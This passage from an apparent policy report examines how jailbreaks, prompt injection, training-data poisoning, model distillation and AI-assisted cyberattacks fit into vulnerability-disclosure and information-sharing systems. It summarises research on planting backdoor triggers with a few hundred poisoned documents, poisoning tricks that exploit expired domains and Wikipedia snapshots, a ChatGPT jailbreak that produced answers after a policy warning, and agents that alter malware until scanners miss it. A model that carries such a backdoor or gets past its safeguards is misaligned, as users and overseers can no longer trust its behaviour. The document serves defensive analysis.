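| What the attacker gains | Content that the chatbots should refuse to produce | The contents of a private entry in an issue tracker | The ability to run code on the agent's computer without human consent |
| Affected versions | None given | 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4 and 17.8 up to 17.8.2, not counting the last version in each range | All before 0.8.5 |
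| What users can do | Nothing specified | Install an unaffected version | Upgrade to 0.8.5 or later |

GitLab and Amazon could change the software around the model. That software has version numbers, and customers can update it. Such a change can work even if the model would still follow the injected text. CERT/CC had no such software to point to with the chatbots, which caused difficulties at four stages.

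**Naming the affected product.** Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), products share a number if they share vulnerable code and should otherwise get separate ones. The chatbots share no code that outsiders know of, so these two jailbreaks could need fifteen numbers. A single number for each jailbreak would be easier to follow but would suggest a common component that someone could repair. Some organisations also update their models continually, and others run their own adapted copies, so an attack or fix that works on one version may not work on another.

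CERT/CC's note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, published in January 2025, describes another ChatGPT jailbreak. When CERT/CC staff tested it, ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row, and some versions of the prompt worked better than others. A tester who stopped at the warning would have concluded that the safeguard worked. A report on a flaw of this kind needs to give the number of attempts and successes, as well as the date and the model, but neither note includes a success rate.

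**Scoring severity.** The usual scoring system, CVSS, rates a vulnerability by how easy it is to exploit and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. A chatbot that writes a phishing email does not damage any of these in its developer's systems. CERT/CC described the two jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but warned that their presence in so many products raised the risk. CVSS scores cannot reflect that added risk because they do not count how many products share a weakness. With prompt injection, severity depends on what the model is allowed to do. Hidden text in an invoice is a nuisance if the model only writes summaries, but it can lead to theft if the model approves payments. The customer knows what the model is allowed to do, but the model's developer may not.

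**Deciding when the flaw is fixed.** In the January note, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but gave no date, version or test result. Five weeks later it notified OpenAI of the next two jailbreaks. The earlier fix may still have stopped the wording it targeted, because blocking one way past a model's restrictions leaves others open. A centre would need to define "fixed" in a way that can be checked, for example as a jailbreak success rate below a stated level on a stated date.

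### Which flaws get a CVE number

The CVE Program leaves most numbering to several hundred numbering authorities, many of which are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. It defines a vulnerability partly by its "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability" and partly by whether it permits "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability therefore depends largely on whether the rule it breaks is a security policy. A developer's ban on writing phishing emails might be one, or it might be a rule about content, in which case a jailbreak is only a way to get content that the developer does not want.

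Some of the program's rules support including flaws in models. A numbering authority must not refuse a number merely because the technology is AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists. Other rules limit which flaws qualify. Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Getting past a detection system should not count either, unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. The reworded invoice that gets past a spam filter would therefore not normally get a number, and the same is probably true of much of the evasion that defenders meet in practice.

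The supplier usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour from its CVE policy. It also generally does not number flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. If a supplier declines to number a flaw that is already public, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation in the program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. An outsider could use this route to get a number for a jailbreak, but neither of the two CERT/CC jailbreak notes includes a CVE number.

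People inside the program have found the question difficult too. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" from its AI working group's survey of members on which cases should get CVE numbers. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft covers prompt injection, and the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. No final version appears to be public. The program's more recent work on AI has mostly concerned software flaws that AI finds, which Gold Eagle, a US government initiative, also deals with.

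NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases its own models, argues for a firmer version of the group's view. It wants CVE numbers assigned to applications and frameworks, and generally not to models, because it considers susceptibility to adversarial inputs a statistical property that application builders must design around. This works well for GitLab's case but not for the chatbots, where one company supplies both the model and the application, and outsiders cannot tell which of them let the request through. Application builders also need to know which models have a weakness before they can design around it, and under NVIDIA's approach they would have to learn this from a source other than CVE records.

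### Weakness types and CERT/CC's notes

While CVE numbers individual flaws, its sister list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), numbers types of flaw. MITRE maintains it and added a view for AI products in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses at that time. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses that often appear in AI products, and four are specific to AI:

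- **CWE-1039:** a recognition system fails to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to mislead it, which is the weakness behind evasion.
- **CWE-1426:** a product does not properly check what a generative model produces against its security, content or privacy policy.
- **CWE-1427:** a product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to separate outside text from the developer's instructions, which is the weakness behind prompt injection.
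- **CWE-1434:** a product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

The two jailbreaks fit CWE-1426 best, because its definition includes content policies. A centre could therefore label a jailbreak by type even if it has no CVE number. The label would be approximate, since MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. A new version of the list, released on 28 October 2026, lets editors record where in an AI system's development a weakness arises, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

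Analysts have rarely used the AI entries so far. A database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, linked 32 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427 after the October release. GCVE lists three for CWE-1426, including CVE-2025-62453, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. The true totals are probably higher, because prompt injection can lead to an ordinary software failure and analysts may file it under that failure instead.

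A flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents, could let an attacker use a prompt, or text that the agent read elsewhere, to run commands on the computer hosting it. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes this as command injection, a weakness much older than language models, and VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands* identifies it as CVE-2026-2256. CERT/CC received neither a patch nor a statement from the supplier. Silence from suppliers is therefore not limited to jailbreaks, though users of MS-Agent at least learned which component to restrict.

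CERT/CC interprets "vulnerability" more broadly than most numbering authorities. It published notes on jailbreaks under its own VU numbers, even though OpenAI's policy would have kept them out of the CVE list. These notes are currently the closest thing to an official public record of a jailbreak that affects several companies.

### How Microsoft and Google separate security from content

Companies that pay researchers for reports have to decide which reports concern security. Microsoft's severity guidelines for AI include a category called "inference manipulation", for attacks that change a model's response to a request without changing the model. Microsoft rates these attacks by their effect on security and assesses content problems separately. Its bounty rules from late 2024 also consider who is affected. Microsoft says that prompt injection typically earns nothing if it affects only the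 person doing it.

Google launched a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside its scope, though Google encourages researchers to report them by other means. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the program pays for flaws that allow "rogue actions" or the theft of sensitive data, with a top reward of $30,000. Prompt injection is an obvious way to cause both, so the exclusion presumably covers prompt injection that only changes what the model writes.

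Both companies treat hidden text in an email that makes an assistant forward private files as a security flaw, and a user persuading a chatbot to write something offensive as a content problem. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain the reasoning. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections against misuse at scale. Jailbreaks resemble abuse risks because the abilities they exploit, such as writing a persuasive email, also make a chatbot useful.

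This division works for a company that wants to protect its own systems and users, but less well for a sharing centre, whose members include the people who will receive the phishing emails. A developer would treat a jailbreak that reliably produces working malware as a content problem, even though it gives everyone else an early warning. A centre that adopted the companies' definition would miss that warning, but accepting every jailbreak would bring in many reports of minor problems, such as rude replies from chatbots.

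### Extending the old process or building a new one

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop held in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when most known attacks on AI had taken place in research settings. The participants mostly avoided sweeping proposals, recommending instead that security staff and AI organisations experiment with extending existing processes to AI, and that organisations using AI set up ways to share information. CERT/CC's 2025 note is in effect one of those experiments. The existing process provided private notice, a publication date, credit for the finders and a permanent record, but it could not identify affected versions or provide a checkable fix, and it gave the developers little reason to reply.

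Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including some for AI, wants to extend the CVE program. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that building on infrastructure everyone already uses is the fastest way to get new standards accepted. The company's main examples of what the program leaves out are poisoned datasets and models with hidden backdoors. The gap may be narrower than the company suggests, because the CVE rules already allow a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious. NVIDIA would track tampered models and poisoned data through supply chain security instead of the CVE program. Neither proposal would have helped much with the two jailbreaks, because Palo Alto Networks does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, and nobody had tampered with the eight chatbots.

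*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may affect. This approach fits the two jailbreaks best. A standard form could have required reports to include the model, the date and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Shared infrastructure could have sent the reports on the same day to all the developers and to firms that had built services on their models. A broad scope would have made DeepSeek's distinction between a jailbreak and a vulnerability much less important. But a better form would not make the flaw easier to remove, and a developer could still decline to answer.

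A broad scope also brings in more reports, and the people who handle them are already struggling. At a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting in July 2026, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that their workloads had risen sharply and were hard to sustain, partly because of duplicates, false positives and invented findings. Those reports concerned ordinary software, where a reviewer can often confirm or reject a finding by running the code. Checking a jailbreak that works one time in 50 takes dozens of attempts on each model, and the reviewer may have to repeat them whenever a developer announces a fix.

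## Poisoning and theft of training data

Most jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit weaknesses that arose by accident in training. An attacker who can change the training data can create a weakness deliberately and choose what triggers it. A few hundred mislabelled invoices were enough to do this to the accounting department's spam filter. A large language model is trained on text that its developer has gathered from the web, so the attacker first has to get poisoned text into that collection, most of which nobody at the company has read.

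### From a web page to a changed model

In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. It describes two ways to poison public datasets with little skill or money.

Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user must download the content themselves. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different content at the listed addresses. This is called "split-view poisoning" because the curator checked one version and later users download another. Buying enough expired domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, but it could cost as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M.

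Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because it publishes a copy of its contents twice a month at known times, and developers train on these copies. Someone who edits a page just before the copying starts can get the edit into the copy, even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

In most of the research, the attacker aims to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then do what the attacker wants. The attacker writes documents in which the trigger comes just before the unwanted behaviour. During training, the model learns to predict what comes next in each document, so it learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger. The developer's tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they are unlikely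 to reveal the backdoor. If a company then uses the model to read invoices, the attacker can set off the behaviour by sending an invoice that contains the trigger.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more data. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To control 0.1 per cent of that, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

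Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

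The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and more elaborate backdoors may need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

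### Clean data can strengthen the poison

If 250 poisoned documents can work in any quantity of clean data, adding more clean data is a poor defence. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can even cause the attack to succeed.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another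 name or none.

The effect also appeared with other behaviours. The table shows how often each model displayed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, learned from old bird names | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
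| Giving harmful or hostile answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading the handwritten digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last is for a small image classifier. Under the same prompt, 4.3 per cent of the original Qwen3-8B's answers were already harmful or hostile, so the poison alone added very little.

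Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. In all of them, the name Michael appears together with a request for numbers, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the number task, and the effect disappears in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that passes to the new model:

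L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its behaviour in response to the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, q is 0 and L stays at 3 per cent.

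The formula matches the general pattern but not every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, which the formula does not explain. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models on poisoned data that the researchers made.

These results complicate the agencies' advice to add non-malicious data when there are few poisoned samples, to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it made the model worse. The kind of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared, but replacing half of the lists only made those answers less frequent.

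A useful report of poisoning has to describe the data that surrounded the poison as well as the poison itself. An analyst who receives a suspicious file would naturally test it by training a small model on that file alone, and in the German experiment the file would have passed this test.

### Four kinds of theft

People use "data theft" and "model theft" for at least four different acts. Two are ordinary intrusions, in which the thief breaks into a computer or misuses an employee's access. The others need only the ability to ask the model questions.

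| What the thief gets | How | Where the traces are |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Copies the files from a server | Server and network logs |
| Training data that a model reveals | Questions the model and analyses its answers | Query logs |
| A model's weights | Copies the files from a server | Server and network logs |
| A model's abilities (model extraction) | Collects large numbers of answers and trains another model on them | Query logs and account records |

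If a thief copies the accounting department's emails from a server, an existing ISAC can handle the report like any other breach. Someone could also get a client's bank details by questioning a chatbot that the company had trained on those emails, which the agencies call model inversion. This leaves no malware, and the server answers questions as it normally does. Only the company that runs the chatbot can check its logs for a pattern of such questions. If the model's weights are public or have been stolen, the questioner can run the model privately, and the victim has no logs to check.

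Common terms blur these differences. R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential* separates ordinary data breaches from "model stealing" and model inversion, but "model stealing" could describe copying a model's weights as well as extracting its abilities. *FMF Information-Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, instead separates vulnerabilities from threats. It lists data poisoning as an example of a vulnerability and puts unauthorised access to models under threats.

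Model extraction also fits badly under "theft of training data". The thief uses the victim model's answers as training data, without taking the data that model was trained on. A centre whose remit covered only theft of training data would, on a strict reading, exclude model extraction, the kind of theft that AI companies have complained about most.

### Distillation as practised and as alleged

The usual way to extract a model's abilities is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or with an open model whose licence permits it. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms of use. Typical methods are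 asking the teacher to write out its reasoning, criticise a draft argument, or grade an answer and explain the grade. Someone who wants help with mathematics also asks for the reasoning, and the Forum acknowledges that each method has innocent uses, which makes detection hard.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported campaigns against their models. Anthropic gave the most detail. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare reported that Google's example was an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

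Volume alone does not identify a distiller. Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a working programmer. Small collections can also be useful. A Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. With translations, these became 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model.

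The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The government also promised in the memo to share what it knew with American AI companies, ASIS International reported.

In a joint security advisory on distillation issued on 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six are the three that Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe resellers known as "transfer stations" that get around geographic restrictions, premium subscriptions that teams of developers share, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

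The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious usage, compare their findings with those of other model providers and cloud platforms, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

Some details in the advisory weaken its case. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as sources include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Their list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so distilling it was authorised by the Forum's definition. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, a programming tool, to write and check its own software, which is an ordinary use of the tool. The evidence of fake accounts and resellers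 still stands, but these details show that even specialists find it hard to distinguish extraction from ordinary use.

### A security threat or a broken contract

The main reply to the accusations is that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is common and lawful. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that it was a standard way of developing AI, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation has also been done publicly in the United States, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites Stanford University's Alpaca model as an early example of the technique.

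Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. The accusers object to how the Chinese companies got access and what they did with it. Anthropic's statement refers to violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict this unless it gives permission.

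News coverage has often presented this as a claim about the law. Fortune wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", and CyberScoop described the advisory as an accusation of illegal distillation. AsiaOne reported that distillation is not illegal. Opening accounts under false names may break other laws, whatever the accounts are used for.

Some people see distillation as a contract dispute, mainly because the model worked as intended and nobody broke into anything. The provider may even have been paid for the answers. Its remedies are to close the accounts, sue, or change its terms. On this view, a sharing centre that circulated warnings about distillers would be helping large companies enforce their terms against competitors.

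Those who treat distillation as a security matter point to its consequences. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could spread without them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites evidence that the Chinese military has sought to use DeepSeek's models. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. A shorter lead gives defenders less time to prepare before attackers have similar tools.

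Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed to the narrowing. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The security argument holds only if distillation made a substantial difference, and the public evidence on that is inconclusive.

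According to Just Security, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate against certain AI security risks. These risks include the theft of AI, such as by distillation, if China, Russia, North Korea or Iran is responsible and the threat to national security is significant. An American start-up that used the same queries to distil a model would fall outside that provision and would presumably face only a contract claim. This distinction is workable as law, but a sharing centre would have trouble applying it to new reports, because a company that notices odd queries often doesn't know who sent them.

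A centre could avoid the problem if it sorted reports by method of access. Fraudsters and hackers, as well as distillers, can use networks of fake accounts and resellers that hide their customers, so members can act on a warning about them without deciding whether distillation is theft. If a developer openly paid for its queries and then broke the terms, the case would be handled as a legal dispute.

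Treating distillation as a cybersecurity threat has already affected who hears about it. Two days after the advisory came out, WaterISAC (2026) passed it on to water and wastewater utilities. Few of these utilities have a model worth distilling, and the agencies addressed their three recommendations to AI companies.

### What a victim can share

The simplest thing to share about tampered data is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. The agencies' guidance advises curators to publish a hash for each item in a dataset, so that anyone who downloads the item can recalculate the hash and discard the item if the two don't match. This stops the expired-domain attack because the replaced content fails the check. It doesn't help if the item was already poisoned when the curator calculated the hash, or if the data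 was gathered by automatic web crawling and has no approved original to compare with.

After a dataset is stolen, the victim can also circulate its hashes, rather than its contents, so that others can recognise copies offered for sale.

Hashes are weaker for recognising poisoned documents, because an attacker can word all 250 differently. It is more useful to name the contaminated source, such as a domain that changed owners or a particular Wikipedia snapshot, along with the trigger and the behaviour it causes. Recipients then need to know whether they trained on that source. The guidance recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and every later change. Without such records, a company could be unable to tell whether a warning applied to it. A company that bought a finished model has the same problem unless the supplier can tell it whether the source was used.

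Victims of model extraction can share patterns of account activity. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts sending identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and using the same payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and in some cases partners confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Sharing matters because the attackers spread their queries among providers, so each provider sees only part of the campaign.

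Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashes would match only exact repeats of a prompt, but Anthropic describes distillers sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exchanging information about distillation through the Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

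### Why victims hesitate

Victims often discover an attack late. The agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's performance usually come from drift, where real-world data has diverged from the training data, and that abrupt changes are more likely to mean an attack. A backdoor doesn't affect performance until someone uses its trigger. By then the developer may have sold the model to many customers, some of whom have built their own products on it. R Street warns that repairing the damage from poisoning could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though it cites no actual case. Even a fraction of that cost would give a company reason to be certain of an attack before telling anyone.

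Distillation can go unnoticed for a long time too. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and called the view this gave it "unprecedented". The September 2026 advisory covers activity that began in late 2024, so some of the activity it warned other companies about was almost two years old.

Trade secrets are another obstacle to sharing. A developer that names a contaminated source reveals what it trains on, which competitors would like to know and copyright owners might use against it. Publishing the exact rules for spotting distillers would help them evade detection. Anthropic's public statement lists the kinds of evidence it used but not the addresses or thresholds. The company can give those to a few trusted partners, but a centre with hundreds of members would find it harder to keep them secret.

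Account patterns can also identify real people. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and the records behind such a finding can include payment details, network addresses and the text of private conversations. Even with names removed, a network address or an unusual prompt may still identify someone. The resellers increase the privacy risk by mixing distillation with unrelated requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and a list of them would have included customers who only wanted to use a chatbot.

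## Conventional cyberattacks carried out with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes brokers who sell stolen access to AI models both to hackers and to the resellers who supply distillers with hidden access. The hackers want a model to help them break into ordinary organisations, much as the gang from the conference used a chatbot to write to two hundred accountants.

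Much of the public evidence on these attacks comes from threat reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can sometimes see attackers using their models. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes the most notable cases rather than typical misuse.

### What AI changes at each step

An attacker first has to find suitable targets. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers asking models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, along with the companies' ties to outside firms. Such mapping used to take a lot of manual work. A company can't do much to hide this information, but it can require two people to approve each payment, which helps even if the attacker knows the staff well.

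AI also makes deception less work. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 automated most of its phishing, including setting up websites, sending the emails and checking who had fallen for them. The group's members stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Recipients can no longer rely much on clumsy wording to spot a phishing email, but they can still check it by calling the supposed sender on a known number.

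The third step is finding software flaws. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's supplier doesn't yet know about. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The count doesn't show which flaws AI helped to find, and better detection may explain part of the rise. AI also produces a lot of attack code that fails. Within days of a fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared, most of them useless and probably written by AI. Users still need to install fixes, but sooner than before, and a sharing centre has to work out which of the supposed attack programs work.

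Writing malware is the most common use of AI in the largest dataset. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to the techniques in ATT&CK. Of these accounts, 560 (67 per cent) had used AI to develop malware. GTG-20006 also had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, modify it until they no longer did. A file fingerprint from one victim may therefore be out of date before other members have loaded it into their filters.

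Fewer attackers use AI to run the operation itself. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. But these accounts scored higher on average than the rest on Anthropic's own risk scale. The share of all accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues note that better detection may have contributed.

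Automation has advanced quickly since then. Privacy Security Academy's *AI Threats Proven Defenses* (2026) gives figures for a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a much faster criminal campaign. The table compares both campaigns with more recent cases. ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands money in return for not publishing it.

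| Attack | Source | Scale | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | Privacy Security Academy | About 30 targets | 80–90% of operations | The rest |
| Russian espionage by GTG-20006 | Anthropic | More than 20 organisations targeted | Much of the work, from phishing to data theft | Directed the intrusions and refined the AI's instructions |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007 | Anthropic | About 50 organisations targeted | Looked for targets and software flaws, partly unattended | Developed the tools and worked directly on some intrusions |
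| Data theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | Anthropic | A software provider and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work | Not stated |
| Theft of login details | SiliconANGLE | Thousands of logins in under six hours | Scanned for logins and collected them, partly unattended | Broke into the first organisation and set up the AI agents |
| Attack on French websites | Otto | Number not stated | Every stage of the intrusion | Set up the system |

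An attack can have many more targets than victims. GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, but Anthropic describes successful intrusions at only three. Degrees of automation are also hard to compare, because "80–90% of operations" could refer to steps, commands or hours. Google's analysts believe the attack on the French websites was the first to run without a person at any stage of the intrusion, though someone still had to build the system and start it.

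Most of the defender's work stays the same when attackers use AI. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that stolen or misused identities were behind 83 per cent of compromises in the second half of 2025, and that attackers were also exploiting unpatched software. Protecting logins, installing updates and limiting what each account can do help whether or not the attacker uses AI. But defenders have less time to respond. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning in the next day's bulletin would have come too late for that victim, though it might still have helped others.

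### What the victim and the AI provider can each see

Someone who receives a well-written phishing email can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, warns that AI assistance is often "invisible in telemetry", the records that security software collects. Sophos could document one case in detail because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine. It concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show.

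Investigators can sometimes tell from the code that an attacker used AI. In the spring of 2026, Google examined a criminal group's program for exploiting a zero-day and found tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. It believed that the model was not Google's own Gemini, but didn't name another. An attacker who deleted the comments would have left much less evidence.

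The provider of the model has a different view of the attack.

| | Victim | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| The email or malware | The version that arrived | Requests and drafts, if the attacker used its model |
| Use of AI | Often unknown | Visible for its own model only |
| Other targets | Usually unknown | Sometimes named in the attacker's requests |
| Damage | Known once the victim discovers the attack | Often unknown, unless the attacker ran the intrusion through the model |
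| The attacker's account | Unknown | Payment and usage records, which may belong to someone else |

If the gang pastes its list of two hundred accountants into a chatbot, the provider could warn the accountants' employers before the first email arrives. If the provider only closes the gang's account, the gang can take the list to another model, and the employers get no warning. Providers also need information from victims. The provider might see only requests for polite emails about unpaid invoices, which many honest customers also make. If a victim sent the provider a copy of the fraudulent email, it could work out which account to investigate.

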